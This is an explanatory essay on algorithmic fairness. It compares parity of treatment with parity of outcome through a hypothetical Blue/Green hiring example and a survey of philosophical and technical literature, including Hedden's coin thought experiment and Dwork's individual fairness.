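# Parity of treatment and parity of outcome in algorithmic fairness

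## Two tests of a hiring decision

Algorithmic fairness studies how to tell whether a decision rule discriminates between groups, and how to build rules that do not. The rule is usually one that a computer applies to large numbers of people, and standard cases include hiring, lending and school admission. Researchers have proposed many rival definitions of a fair rule, most of them short statements in probability theory. Some of these formalize what people already meant by fairness in ordinary life. For example, one employer may defend a hiring rule by pointing out that applicants with the same credentials have the same chance of a job, whatever their race or sex, while another may point out that the firm hires the same share of every group.

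Parity of treatment means that applicants with the same permitted characteristics have the same chance of being hired, whatever their group. Parity of outcome, also called demographic parity or statistical parity, means that the same proportion of applicants from each group is hired. When the groups differ in their credentials, an employer who achieves one will usually not come close to the other, and simple arithmetic can show why.

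### Notation

A is the protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law widely forbids discrimination. T stands for the permitted variables, the applicant's characteristics that a decision may depend on, such as a trade certificate. D is the decision, which is 1 if the employer hires the applicant and 0 if not. Y is qualification, meaning whether the applicant would do the job well. Nobody knows Y when the decision is made, and a certificate is at best evidence of it.

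The selection rate of group a, P(D = 1 | A = a), is the probability that an applicant from that group receives a job offer. The group's base rate, P(Y = 1 | A = a), is the probability that an applicant from that group is qualified.

Two quantities are independent when learning one of them is no help in guessing the other. Suppose someone has to bet on whether a particular applicant got the job. If D is independent of A, the applicant's group is worthless information for the bet. Parity of outcome is exactly this:

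P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = a′) for every pair of groups a and a′

or, in the usual shorthand, D ⊥ A.

For conditional independence, sort the applicants into piles first, so that everyone in a pile has the same permitted variables. Statisticians call the piles strata. Now the person placing the bet already knows which stratum the applicant is in, and the group must add nothing to that. Parity of treatment is this condition:

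P(D = 1 | A = a, T = t) = P(D = 1 | A = a′, T = t) for every pair of groups and every value t

or D ⊥ A | T. It is weaker than it may look in two respects. It compares applicants only within a stratum, so an employer who perversely preferred people without certificates would satisfy it, provided the preference applied equally to every group. And it has force only in strata that contain members of more than one group. If no one from a group holds a particular certificate, there is no chance of theirs to compare with anybody else's.

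### Blue and Green applicants

A hypothetical employer has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, Blue and Green. Among them, 600 Blues and 300 Greens hold a certificate, which is the only variable the employer may consider. The employer hires a random half of the applicants with the certificate and a random tenth of those without it.

This gives 340 Blue hires, 300 with certificates and 40 without, for a selection rate of 34%. It gives 220 Green hires, 150 with certificates and 70 without, for a rate of 22%. Parity of treatment holds because certified applicants have a 50% chance of being hired and uncertified applicants a 10% chance, whether they are Blue or Green. Parity of outcome fails because the two groups' selection rates differ by 12 percentage points.

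Independence is symmetrical, so we can also test it by comparing the people hired with the people who applied. If D is independent of A, both have the same mix of groups. Here half the applicants are Blue, but 61% of the hires are. Among certified applicants, however, two thirds are Blue, and so are two thirds of those hired.

An employer can fill the same 560 posts in many other ways. The table gives the chance of a job under four rules.

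| Rule | Certified Blue | Certified Green | Uncertified Blue | Uncertified Green | All Blue | All Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate rule | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 34% | 22% |
| Equalised rule | 40% | 70% | 10% | 10% | 28% | 28% |
| Offsetting rule | 45% | 35% | 2.5% | 25% | 28% | 28% |
| Lottery | 28% | 28% | 28% | 28% | 28% | 28% |

The equalised rule gives each group 280 posts. It moves 60 posts from certified Blues to certified Greens and leaves the uncertified applicants' posts unchanged. This achieves parity of outcome but not parity of treatment, because a certified Green now has a 70% chance of being hired and a certified Blue has a 40% chance. Under both rules, 450 of the 560 workers hired are certified.

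Rates of 70% and 40% are not the only way to hire 28% of each group. The employer could instead raise the rate for uncertified Greens, or spread the change over all four cells. But it cannot hire 28% of each group while still giving every certified applicant a 50% chance, because half of the certified Blues is 300 people and only 280 posts can go to Blues.

### When a rule can meet both conditions

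The conflict in the example comes from a general fact about averages. For any rule at all, a group's selection rate is the average of the chances in its strata, weighted by how many of the group's members are in each:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = Σₜ P(D = 1 | A = a, T = t) × P(T = t | A = a)

Under parity of treatment the chance of a job within a stratum is the same for every group, so it depends on t alone. Call it h(t). Then

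P(D = 1 | A = a) = Σₜ h(t) × P(T = t | A = a) = E[h(T) | A = a]

where E stands for the average, here over the group's own distribution of T. The function h is common to all groups and only the weights differ. A rule with parity of treatment therefore has parity of outcome exactly when the average of h(T) comes out equal in every group.

With a single yes-or-no permitted variable, the gap between two groups reduces to a product. Let h₁ be the chance with a certificate and h₀ the chance without:

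gap = (h₁ − h₀) × (share of Blues certified − share of Greens certified)

In the example, the gap between the two groups' hiring rates is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Both conditions can hold together only if the certificate makes no difference to anyone's chance of being hired or the two groups hold certificates at the same rate. The shares of Blue and Green applicants with certificates are fixed at 60% and 30%, so the only way to fill 560 posts and meet both conditions is a lottery that gives every applicant a 28% chance. The lottery cuts the number of certified hires from 450 to about 252.

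Parity of treatment requires the certificate to count equally for Blues and Greens, but leaves open how much it should count. An employer who filled all 560 posts with certificate holders would hire 62% of those in each group, and the product shows that the gap in selection rates would widen to almost 19 points. The lottery, the certificate rule and this stricter rule all satisfy parity of treatment, with gaps of 0, 12 and 19 points.

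If T takes more than two values, both conditions can also hold by coincidence. Suppose 40% of Blues have no certificate, 20% have a basic one and 40% have an advanced one, while the figures for Greens are 30%, 40% and 30%. An employer who hires 10%, 30% and 50% of applicants from the three levels will hire 30% of each group. Both conditions hold even though certificates affect hiring and the groups differ in their certificates, because the Blues' surplus at the top offsets their surplus at the bottom. A small change in the hiring rates can upset this balance. If the employer hired 40% from the middle level instead of 30%, the overall rates would be 32% for Blues and 34% for Greens.

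Only a lottery or groups with identical distributions of T can guarantee both conditions without luck of this kind. If the groups have different shares of their members at some value t, a rule that hires everyone at t and nobody else treats like applicants alike but selects the groups at different rates. If h differs between two values of T, the rule gives different selection rates to two groups concentrated at different ones of those values.

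Some institutions do choose the lottery. In *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017) give public secondary schools as a case where equal rates are a suitable requirement. Parents should be able to send a child to any school in their neighbourhood regardless of background, and schools often achieve this by drawing applicants' names at random. Nothing about the child is supposed to count, so T is empty and the two conditions become the same, which is rarely the case for employers.

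### Equal totals can hide unequal treatment

Equal selection rates do not guarantee parity of treatment either. Under the offsetting rule in the table, the employer selects 45% of certified Blues and 35% of certified Greens, but only 2.5% of uncertified Blues and 25% of uncertified Greens. Each group gets 280 posts, and selection rates alone would not reveal that every applicant has a different chance from an applicant in the other group with the same credentials.

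Ritov and colleagues count it as a defect of parity of outcome that differences within parts of the population can cancel out in the total, though they add that this is rare in practice. They seem right about two opposite preferences that happen to match in size, since few employers would adopt such a pair on purpose. But the equalised rule also produces equal totals while giving similar applicants different chances, and an employer who adjusts hiring to equalise the totals will produce that pattern deliberately.

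Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley are a well-known case of unequal totals. In the autumn of 1973 the graduate division admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, and allegations of bias followed. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, whose analysis Ritov and colleagues cite, compared men and women within each department and found a "small but statistically significant bias in favor of women". Women had applied more often to departments that admitted few people of either sex. With department as the permitted variable, the admissions failed both conditions, because the totals favoured men and treatment within departments slightly favoured women.

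Both errors of inference occur in public argument. The American Civil Liberties Union reported that a Black adult in Washington State was 2.8 times as likely as a white adult to face a misdemeanour cannabis charge. Ritov and colleagues object that this figure does not account for how many people in each group use cannabis, so it cannot by itself establish that the police target Black residents. They raise unequal use only as a possibility, so the figure does not rule out targeting either. Settling the question would require charging rates among users in each group.

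### Blindness is a different condition

A hiring rule is blind if it does not take the protected attribute A as an input. Many people first think of a fair rule this way. Some papers call blindness "treatment parity", which is easily confused with parity of treatment, but a rule can satisfy either one without the other.

Let X stand for everything that the employer does feed into the rule, including T and perhaps much else. A blind employer gives every applicant with the same X the same chance, so D is independent of A given X. (If the rule involves a random draw, the draw must not itself depend on A.) That is a conditional independence, but X is often a longer list than T. Given T alone, the chance for a member of group a is again an average:

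P(D = 1 | A = a, T = t) = Σₓ g(x) × P(X = x | A = a, T = t)

where g(x) is the chance that the employer gives to an applicant with inputs x. This is the earlier calculation repeated one level down. If Blues and Greens with the same certificate differ in the remaining inputs, and those inputs affect the decision, the averages will usually differ.

The employer in the example might also use postcodes. Of the 600 certified Blues, 450 live in the north of the city and 150 in the south; of the 300 certified Greens, 60 live in the north and 240 in the south. The employer never learns anyone's group, and hires 60% of certified northerners, 20% of certified southerners and 10% of everyone without a certificate. A certified northerner has the same chance of being hired whether Blue or Green. But the employer hires 300 of the 600 certified Blues (50%) and 84 of the 300 certified Greens (28%). The rule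 is blind, and it satisfies conditional independence given certificate and postcode. If only the certificate is a permitted variable, the rule fails parity of treatment by 22 percentage points.

The postcode here is a proxy, a variable that carries information about the protected attribute. A similar dispute exists in car insurance, where insurers in the United States have for decades charged drivers in mostly minority neighbourhoods more than drivers in mostly white ones, citing a higher risk of accidents. According to Ritov and colleagues, consumer advocates suspect that this is a way around laws against discriminatory pricing, since a driver's postcode is a good guide to race in a segregated area. Counting the postcode as a permitted variable decides the dispute in the insurers' favour, because a premium that depends only on the postcode then meets the condition automatically. In a perfectly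 segregated city, no postcode would contain members of both groups, so there would be no pairs of drivers to compare and any set of premiums would pass. The formula doesn't specify which variables belong in T, so whoever applies it has to make that substantive choice.

An employer can also satisfy parity of treatment without being blind. Suppose the employer in the postcode example leaves the chances for Blues unchanged but hires 90% of certified Greens from the north and 40% of those from the south. The employer then hires 54 northern and 96 southern Greens, or 150 of the 300, so a certified applicant now has a 50% chance in either group. To do this, the employer had to look at each applicant's group and weigh the postcode differently for Blues and Greens. Blindness guarantees parity of treatment only when the employer uses no inputs beyond the permitted variables.

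A stricter form of blindness requires that decisions make no explicit use of protected attributes or their proxies. Sharad Goel calls this requirement anti-classification in a talk abstract posted under the title *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*. How much it adds to blindness depends on which variables count as proxies. In the Blue and Green example, the certificate carries information about group, since two thirds of certificate holders are Blue. An employer who removed every such variable would have no way to tell applicants apart and would have to choose by lottery again.

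### From independence to conditional parity

The conditional version developed partly in response to proposals for plain independence. Zemel and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, wanted an algorithm that gives members of a protected group favourable classifications at the same rate as the population as a whole. With two groups, this means equal selection rates, because the overall rate is a weighted average of the two groups' rates and can equal one only if it equals both. They also wanted similar individuals to receive similar treatment, and called the two aims group fairness and individual fairness.

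Edwards and Storkey (2015) built on this in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*. They began with the statement "A decision is fair if it does not depend upon a sensitive variable", which almost anyone would accept but which could mean blindness, parity of treatment or parity of outcome. They rejected blindness because correlated variables can still carry information about the removed attribute, and they defined fairness as equal selection rates. Their measure of discrimination is the absolute difference between the two groups' selection rates, which would be 0.12 for the certificate rule above.

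Edwards and Storkey tried to lower that number by training a neural network to re-encode each person's data while a second network, the adversary, was trained to predict the person's group from the encoding. The better the adversary did, the more they penalized the encoder. They note that the encoder can always defeat the adversary by giving everyone the same code. That would be the lottery again, since an employer who receives identical files can only choose at random. So they also rewarded the encoder for keeping information that helps predict the target, and scored the finished classifiers by accuracy minus a multiple of the discrimination measure. The user chooses the multiple, based on how much accuracy they would give up for a smaller gap.

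In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that this kind of independence discards too much information. Race and income are correlated, so a lender whose decisions must be independent of race has to ignore part of what it knows about income. The reader proposed choosing a small set of allowable variables, such as income, and requiring only that race make no further difference once those are known. This is parity of treatment. Other participants asked what makes a variable allowable. The reader conceded that with many allowable variables the requirement could rule out almost nothing, because an algorithm could infer a person's race from the combination.

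Ritov and colleagues generalized the idea and named it conditional parity. They begin with the example of a woman at a consulting firm who complains that her employer treats her worse than the men in her position. By comparing herself with those men, she accepts that the firm may treat other positions differently and pay senior staff more. They argue that any complaint of discrimination has to specify both the protected attribute and the attributes on which the firm may legitimately distinguish. In their definition, a quantity x satisfies parity with respect to a, conditional on z, if the distribution of x given a and z is the same for every value of a.

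If x is the decision and a is the protected attribute, the choice of z produces the familiar conditions. An empty z gives parity of outcome, z = T gives parity of treatment, and z = Y gives equalized odds. Under equalized odds, the chance of being hired is the same across groups among qualified applicants, and also among unqualified ones. The decision need not be yes-or-no. If x is a salary or an insurance premium, its whole distribution, not just its average, must match across groups within each stratum of z.

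If x is a score that satisfies conditional parity, then so does anything the employer computes from x alone, such as a decision to hire everyone above 70 points. This is no longer guaranteed if the employer sets separate cut-offs for Blues and Greens, because the decision then depends on the group as well as the score.

Groups in real records will differ a little by chance, so requiring exact equality is too strict. Ritov and colleagues develop a statistical test for departures from conditional parity. They also define approximate conditional parity, which allows the distributions for different groups to differ by up to a chosen tolerance. If we measure distance as the difference in hiring chances, the certificate rule satisfies parity of treatment exactly and parity of outcome to within 0.12. The equalised rule satisfies parity of outcome exactly, but parity of treatment only to within 0.30,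 because certified Greens have a 70% chance of being hired and certified Blues have a 40% chance.

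## The case for treating equally qualified applicants alike

The equalised rule hires the same share of Blues and Greens, but a certified Blue can complain that their chance of a job would have been 30 percentage points higher if they were Green and otherwise the same. People who find this complaint decisive hold that an employer should satisfy parity of treatment, whatever selection rates result. They call two applicants equally qualified when both have the same values of the permitted variables T, even if their qualification Y differs.

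Their case rests on four arguments.

- Like cases: fairness requires an employer to treat like cases alike. Applicants with the same permitted variables are alike in every respect that may affect the decision. They should therefore have the same chance, whatever their group.
- Individual claims: it is individuals who apply for jobs, and fairness is owed to them. An employer cannot make up for wronging one applicant by favouring another from the same group. Equal totals therefore cannot excuse unequal chances for similar applicants.
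- Responsibility: an employer answers for its own decisions and not for every earlier injustice. If Greens hold fewer certificates because their schools were worse, the employer did not cause that. It acts fairly if it adds no further difference of its own.
- Checking: a requirement is of little use unless outsiders can tell whether an employer meets it, and many hiring systems are secret or too complex to follow. Anyone with records of applicants and decisions can check parity of treatment. It is therefore a suitable requirement to impose.

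All four take for granted a list of permitted variables, though they need different things from it.

### Alike in what respect?

Almost everyone accepts that like cases should be treated alike, partly because the principle leaves open which cases are alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* shows that both sides of a well-known dispute can appeal to it. US courts use COMPAS, software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news site ProPublica compared defendants who later behaved alike and objected that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, compared defendants with the same score and replied that Black and white defendants went on to reoffend at similar rates.

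The same ambiguity arises in hiring. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) imagines an exam that 100 women and 100 men take. Among the women, 60 of the 66 who are well prepared get an A, as do 20 of the 34 who are unprepared. Among the men, 16 of the 38 who are well prepared get an A, as do 5 of the 62 who are unprepared. An A is about equally good evidence of preparation for both sexes, because 75% of the women and 76% of the men who get one are well prepared.

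Suppose an employer hires everyone with an A. This satisfies parity of treatment if the grade is the permitted variable, but a prepared woman has a 91% chance of being hired and a prepared man a 42% chance. The prepared man can also invoke the like-cases principle, since he resembles the prepared women in what the grade was supposed to measure.

A defender can answer that the employer sees grades, not preparation, and can treat people alike only on the information it has. That seems right about a single decision, but it does not justify relying on this exam if a better one is available. The argument for treating like cases alike depends on the permitted variables capturing the relevant similarity reasonably well in every group. In his abstract for *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Sharad Goel comes closer to identifying that similarity when he argues that it is often preferable to treat similarly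 risky people similarly.

The principle also gives an employer no reason to treat unlike cases differently. Airport staff scan every passenger's bag although passengers do not all pose the same risk, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people see this as fair. If an employer should prefer certified applicants to uncertified ones, the reason must be something else, such as the value of good work.

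### Degrees of likeness

Parity of treatment places no limit on how differently an employer may treat two people whose permitted variables differ only slightly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a principle that covers such pairs, now usually called individual fairness. It starts from a similarity metric d, which gives every pair of people a distance, from 0 if they do not differ in any way relevant to the task up to 1. A decision rule M gives each person x a probability distribution M(x) over the possible outcomes, and it must satisfy

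D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x and y

where D measures how far apart two distributions are. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. One choice for D is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each outcome. When the only outcomes are hire and reject, this is just the difference between two people's chances of being hired. Applicants at a distance of 0.05 may have chances that differ by at most five percentage points.

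An employer may choose whichever rule serves it best, as long as the rule satisfies the condition. At least one rule always does, because a lottery gives every applicant the same chance.

Suppose a regulator sets the distance between a certified and an uncertified applicant at 0.2, and the distance between two applicants with the same certificate status at 0. The certificate rule is now unfair, because its chances of 50% and 10% differ by 40 points and the limit is 20. An employer who fills the 560 posts and favours certified applicants as much as the limit allows will hire 39% of them and 19% of the others. The selection rates are then 31% for Blues and 25% for Greens.

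No rule within the regulator's limit can produce a gap of more than those six points. Dwork and colleagues tie this bound to the Earthmover distance, the least total movement needed to turn one group's distribution into the other's. Here 30% of Greens would have to move a distance of 0.2, from uncertified to certified, so the Earthmover distance is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Dwork and colleagues prove that individual fairness guarantees roughly equal selection rates if and only if the Earthmover distance is small.

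A metric thus determines which characteristics count and how much. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They call justifying access to such a metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework.

Small technical choices in defining a metric can greatly change how similar two applicants appear. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives a hiring example in which one component of the metric is the difference in two applicants' job experience divided by the largest such difference in the data. If the largest difference is ten years, applicants with two and six years' experience are 0.4 apart on that component. If one very experienced applicant raises the largest difference to 40 years, the same two people are only 0.1 apart, and an employer who could distinguish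 between them before may no longer be able to.

Asking experts to judge every pair of applicants is impractical. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) considers asking a panel about a small sample of pairs instead. No sample can guarantee fairness for all the other pairs, so the paper aims for a weaker guarantee.

### What an individual can claim

The individual-claims argument is most persuasive against rules that equalise totals carelessly. One practice Dwork and colleagues want to prevent is doing business with the "wrong" members of a protected group, possibly to prove a point. An employer could hire 28% of Greens by picking those least suited to the work. The total would look fair, but the well-suited Greens the employer rejected would have good reason to complain.

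But parity of treatment is also a statement about groups. Suppose equal numbers of Blue men, Blue women, Green men and Green women are certified, and an employer hires 70% of the certified Blue men, 30% of the Blue women, 30% of the Green men and 70% of the Green women. The employer has then hired half of the certified Blues, half of the Greens, half of the men and half of the women. Parity of treatment holds for colour and for sex separately, yet a certified Blue woman has less than half the chance of being hired that a certified Blue man has.

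If individuals are owed equal treatment, they are owed more than parity of treatment. Each person's chance should depend only on the permitted variables. Individual fairness ensures this if its metric puts people with the same values of those variables at distance 0. Parity of treatment lets an employer use a reference that is not on the list of permitted variables, provided its effects average out between the groups. The stricter condition forbids this, so anyone who relies on the individual-claims argument has to list every variable that may count.

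### Coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden devised a thought experiment to find out which group comparisons are necessary for fairness. Each person in a population receives a random coin labelled with its exact chance of landing heads. People are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A predictor uses the label on each person's coin as that person's score, and predicts that the coin will land heads if the score is above 0.5.

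Hedden considers this predictor perfectly fair. It bases each prediction on the one relevant fact about the person, regardless of room, and no other method would predict better. He then puts 20 people in each room. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads as often as their labels imply, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The results differ between the rooms on all ten of the following measures.

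| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positives (share of tails people predicted heads) | 30% | 40% |
| False negatives (share of heads people predicted tails) | 10% | 40% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Heads predictions that prove right | 75% | 60% |
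| Tails predictions that prove right | 87.5% | 60% |
| Predictions that prove wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Researchers have proposed equality on each of these as a condition of fairness, and the first row is parity of outcome. Hedden concludes that none of them is necessary, because a fair predictor can violate them all. The only criterion on his list that he does not reject is calibration within groups, which requires that, among people with a given score, the share who turn out positive is the same in every group and equals the score.

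Parity of treatment was not on the list, but Hedden's predictor satisfies it too if the coin's label is the permitted variable and the room is the protected attribute. The prediction depends only on the label, so people with the same label get the same prediction in either room. In Hedden's numbers no label occurs in both rooms, so the condition holds trivially. It would still hold if some people with 0.75 coins moved to Room B, because the predictor would still predict heads for them.

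A condition can survive one example without being necessary for fairness, as Hedden acknowledges about calibration. In a footnote he also describes a variant that is awkward for parity of treatment. The coins have no labels, but everyone knows that each coin in Room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and each coin in Room B has a 0.3 chance. Calibrated scores must then differ by room. If the room is not a permitted variable, people who are alike in every permitted respect get different scores. Hedden allows that this may be a real dilemma, but he would rather give up blindness than calibration.

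A defender of parity of treatment could accept less accurate scores, or could add the room to the permitted variables, which would leave nothing to compare. The problem does not arise in the original example because the label contains everything there is to know about a coin, but few lists of permitted variables are nearly that complete.

### Do applicants resemble coins?

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept Hedden's argument but dispute its relevance to most machine learning. As Hertweck (2023) explains in a summary of the paper, someone can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, without looking at any other coin. An employer cannot test a job applicant this way and instead predicts the applicant's performance from how other people performed. Group comparisons may still be necessary for such predictions.

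This difference also matters for parity of treatment. Suppose that 70% of certified Blues would do the job well and 90% of certified Greens would, perhaps because Greens had to overcome more to get the certificate. An employer who gives every certified applicant the same chance satisfies parity of treatment, but certified Greens can object that they are better candidates on average, which the certificate, unlike the label on a coin, doesn't show.

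Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes Hedden's reason for keeping calibration, which is that without it the same score would have different evidential value for people in different groups. Hu argues that each person belongs to many groups, and that calibration for one of them does not settle what the score indicates about that person. In one of Hu's examples, young and old drivers with the same score both have accidents at a rate of 3 in 80. But among those young drivers, the rate is 2 in 80 for those with good credit and 4 in 80 for those with bad credit. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group.

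Parity of treatment partly avoids this objection because it compares decisions and makes no claim about anyone's true probability of doing well. But the objection applies again when an employer justifies using a certificate by saying that certified people perform better, since the employer is then judging a person by how a group performs. Calibration may also matter less in hiring. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that in ordinary hiring we do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias.

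Rooms may be a poor stand-in for race or sex. Hedden concedes that room membership is not socially constructed, has no history of oppression and does not influence which coin a person gets. He replies that one clear case is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness. This reply works against the view that fairness always requires equal error rates or equal selection rates, but not against the narrower view that fairness requires them between groups with a history of disadvantage.

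The philosopher David Gray Grant, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, notes that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would repay a loan have trouble showing it. Under parity of treatment, lenders compare them only with applicants who have equally little evidence that they would repay.

### Error rates as evidence

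Hellman gives the fullest defence of comparing errors. In her view, calibration and similar measures concern what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns what to do. Every decision-maker has to weigh false positives against false negatives. Airport security accepts many needless searches to avoid missing one terrorist, while criminal courts let many guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one. Fairness requires striking the same balance for each group. Juries would plainly be treating defendants unequally if they needed proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants but could convict Black defendants on the balance of probabilities.

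A natural test for this is to compare the ratio of false positive to false negative rates across groups. Hellman recommends the comparison but does not treat a difference as proof of unfairness, because the ratio also depends on who is in each group. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met, a court with unchanged standards would release far more of them than if the police had arrested only strong suspects. In Hedden's rooms, the ratio is 3 in one room and 1 in the other, although the predictor applies the same cut-off of 0.5 in both.

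Hellman thinks that unequal ratios between groups such as Black and white defendants are still a reason to investigate. The data may be wrong, as when arrest records reflect where the police patrol, or a decision based on accurate data may compound an earlier injustice. Hedden agrees that violating the criteria he rejects can be evidence of unfairness, so the two disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hellman also thinks fairness requires that people about whom there is the same evidence face the same balance of errors. This conditional standard is close to parity of treatment with the evidence as T, though she would also ask how good the evidence is.

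### What an employer answers for

Hedden's closing remarks support the responsibility argument. He says that when a fair predictor leads to unjust results, the injustice may lie in society's background conditions, and the best remedy may be to change those. He compares this to charging drivers for using busy roads. A city worried about the effect on poorer people could keep the charge and cut their income tax. Similarly, a government could improve the schools that Greens attend and let employers treat certificates alike.

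However, Hedden's argument concerns predictors, not how people use them. One possible remedy he lists is to set different risk thresholds for different groups when acting on a prediction. An employer who did that would violate parity of treatment while using a predictor that Hedden calls fair. The coin example therefore does not show that an employer should use the same cut-off for everyone.

The responsibility argument also needs a clear distinction between earlier injustices and the employer's own choices, and the choice of permitted variables can blur it. In *Just Machines*, Castro describes a school system that wants to hire effective teachers. It looks at which past hires raised their students' test scores most, finds that they came from certain colleges, and calls back only applicants from those colleges, which are not diverse. But minority teachers tended to work in schools with more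 minority students, which had less money, and the lack of money held test scores down.

If college is the permitted variable, this rule satisfies parity of treatment perfectly. Castro objects that popular fairness measures capture only formal fairness, the equal and impartial application of rules, which can coexist with wrongful bias. He makes this objection to calibration, equal error rates and a causal definition, but it applies at least as strongly to parity of treatment. In his example, a school system measured teachers by test scores that its own funding had depressed, so it can hardly describe the resulting difference as someone else's injustice. The argument for treating equally qualified applicants alike works best when the variable measures something the job needs and the employer did not shape its distribution.

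### Checking a system from outside

As Hedden notes, anyone can check a statistical criterion without looking inside the algorithm, which may be a trade secret or opaque. An auditor can check parity of treatment using each past applicant's group, permitted variables and decision. Checking equalized odds requires knowing who would have done the job well, which employers seldom find out about the people they rejected. Parity of outcome is even easier to check than parity of treatment because it requires only each applicant's group and decision, so ease of checking favours parity of treatment over equalized odds but not over parity of outcome.

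A long list of permitted variables makes the check harder. Ten yes-or-no variables create 1,024 strata, so 2,000 applicants would average fewer than two per stratum, and many strata would contain nobody to compare. The auditor could merge strata or fit a statistical model, but either would require assumptions about which applicants are alike. An employer that chooses its own list can also make the test easier to pass by adding variables, so the checking argument depends on a short list set by someone other than the employer.

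Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, propose a test of how a model uses its inputs. The test uses Shapley values, which split the difference between a person's prediction and the average prediction into contributions from each feature. They say a model achieves equal treatment if the distribution of these contributions is the same in every group, or S(f, X) ⊥ A, where S(f, X) is the list of contributions that model f assigns to a person with features X, and A is the person's group.

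This is a different requirement from parity of treatment. Under the certificate rule, the average chance of being hired is 28%. Having a certificate adds 22 percentage points to that average, and lacking one subtracts 18. The rule gives certificates the same weight for everyone, but 60% of Blues and only 30% of Greens have one, so the rule treats the groups unequally by Mougan and colleagues' definition.

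Their definition is stricter than parity of outcome. Since the contributions add up to the prediction, groups with the same distribution of contributions must have the same distribution of predictions. The converse is false, as they show with a model that adds two features. Suppose Blues do well on a written test and badly at interview, Greens do the reverse, and the two groups' total scores have the same distribution. Outcomes are then equal even though the contributions differ. A defender of parity of treatment would see no unequal treatment here, provided the test and the interview are both permitted.

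Mougan and colleagues present their definition as a formal version of the liberal idea that individuals deserve equal treatment whatever their protected characteristics. They object that requiring equal outcomes may force a model to favour one group when the other has better prospects. But any model that meets their definition also equalises outcomes, so the objection applies to their definition too.

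The method is more useful as a diagnostic. Mougan and colleagues train a second model, called an inspector, to guess a person's group from each variable's contribution to the prediction. On US census data about income, inspectors could tell racial groups apart better from these contributions than from the predictions alone. Education was an important source of the difference, while weekly working hours mattered less. Mougan and colleagues call education a "highly discriminatory proxy". If education is a permitted variable, the same result shows only that the groups differ in education and that the model uses it.

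## The case for equal selection rates across groups

Under the certificate rule, the employer hires 34% of Blues and 22% of Greens, because twice as many Blues as Greens hold a certificate. Defenders of parity of treatment take that difference as given, while supporters of parity of outcome ask how it arose and what will happen if employers keep acting on it. Supporters have four independent grounds for equal selection rates, each of which applies in different circumstances. The certificates may understate what Greens can do. Greens may instead have fewer skills because of an injustice that the employer would make worse. Jobs also lead to further opportunities, so a group that gets fewer of them now may have fewer qualifications later. Finally, some goods should go to people regardless of merit.

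### Errors of measurement

Suppose 600 people in each group have the skill the job needs, but the examiners who award the certificate wrongly fail half of the skilled Greens. The records will be the same as in the example, with 600 certified Blues and 300 certified Greens. Under the certificate rule, a skilled Blue has a 50% chance of a job, while a skilled Green has a 30% chance, the average of 50% for those who passed and 10% for those who failed.

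The equalised rule, which hires 70% of certified Greens and 40% of certified Blues, now looks much better. Skilled applicants have a 40% chance of being hired in either group and unskilled applicants have a 10% chance, so the rule treats equally skilled applicants the same even though it treats certificates differently.

But this correction gives all the extra posts to Greens who passed, while the 300 skilled Greens whom the examiners failed still have only a 10% chance. An employer who could find a better test would do more good by using it.

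The employer also has to know that the test is biased, but it cannot observe the skill directly to check. Anyone who wants equal selection rates on this ground therefore has to assume something about how skilled the groups really are.

### Worldviews

In 2016 Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian proposed a framework for stating such assumptions. Their "construct space" contains the features on which an employer would like to base a decision, such as sales ability. Their "observed space" contains the features the employer can observe, such as those on a CV. Under the worldview "what you see is what you get", the two spaces match closely, so groups that differ in observed features also differ in true ability. Under the worldview "we're all equal", the groups have the same true abilities, and any difference in observed features comes from the measurement.

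Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, work out which test suits each assumption. With hiring as the decision and Y as true qualification, a rule amplifies disparity in their sense if

|P(D = 1 | A = a) − P(D = 1 | A = a′)| > |P(Y = 1 | A = a) − P(Y = 1 | A = a′)|

A real difference between groups can justify an equally large difference in selection rates, but no larger one. A worldview supports a test if, whenever the worldview holds, a perfectly accurate rule passes the test and every rule that passes avoids amplifying the real difference between groups.

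If the groups are equally qualified, the gap in base rates is zero, so any gap in selection rates amplifies it. A perfectly accurate rule would then select both groups at the same rate, so "we're all equal" supports parity of outcome. If the records are accurate, equalized odds meets both demands. The gap in selection rates then equals the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between a qualified and an unqualified applicant's chances of selection. That difference cannot exceed 1, so the selection gap cannot exceed the gap in base rates. If the permitted variables record qualification perfectly, equalized odds and parity of treatment are the same condition.

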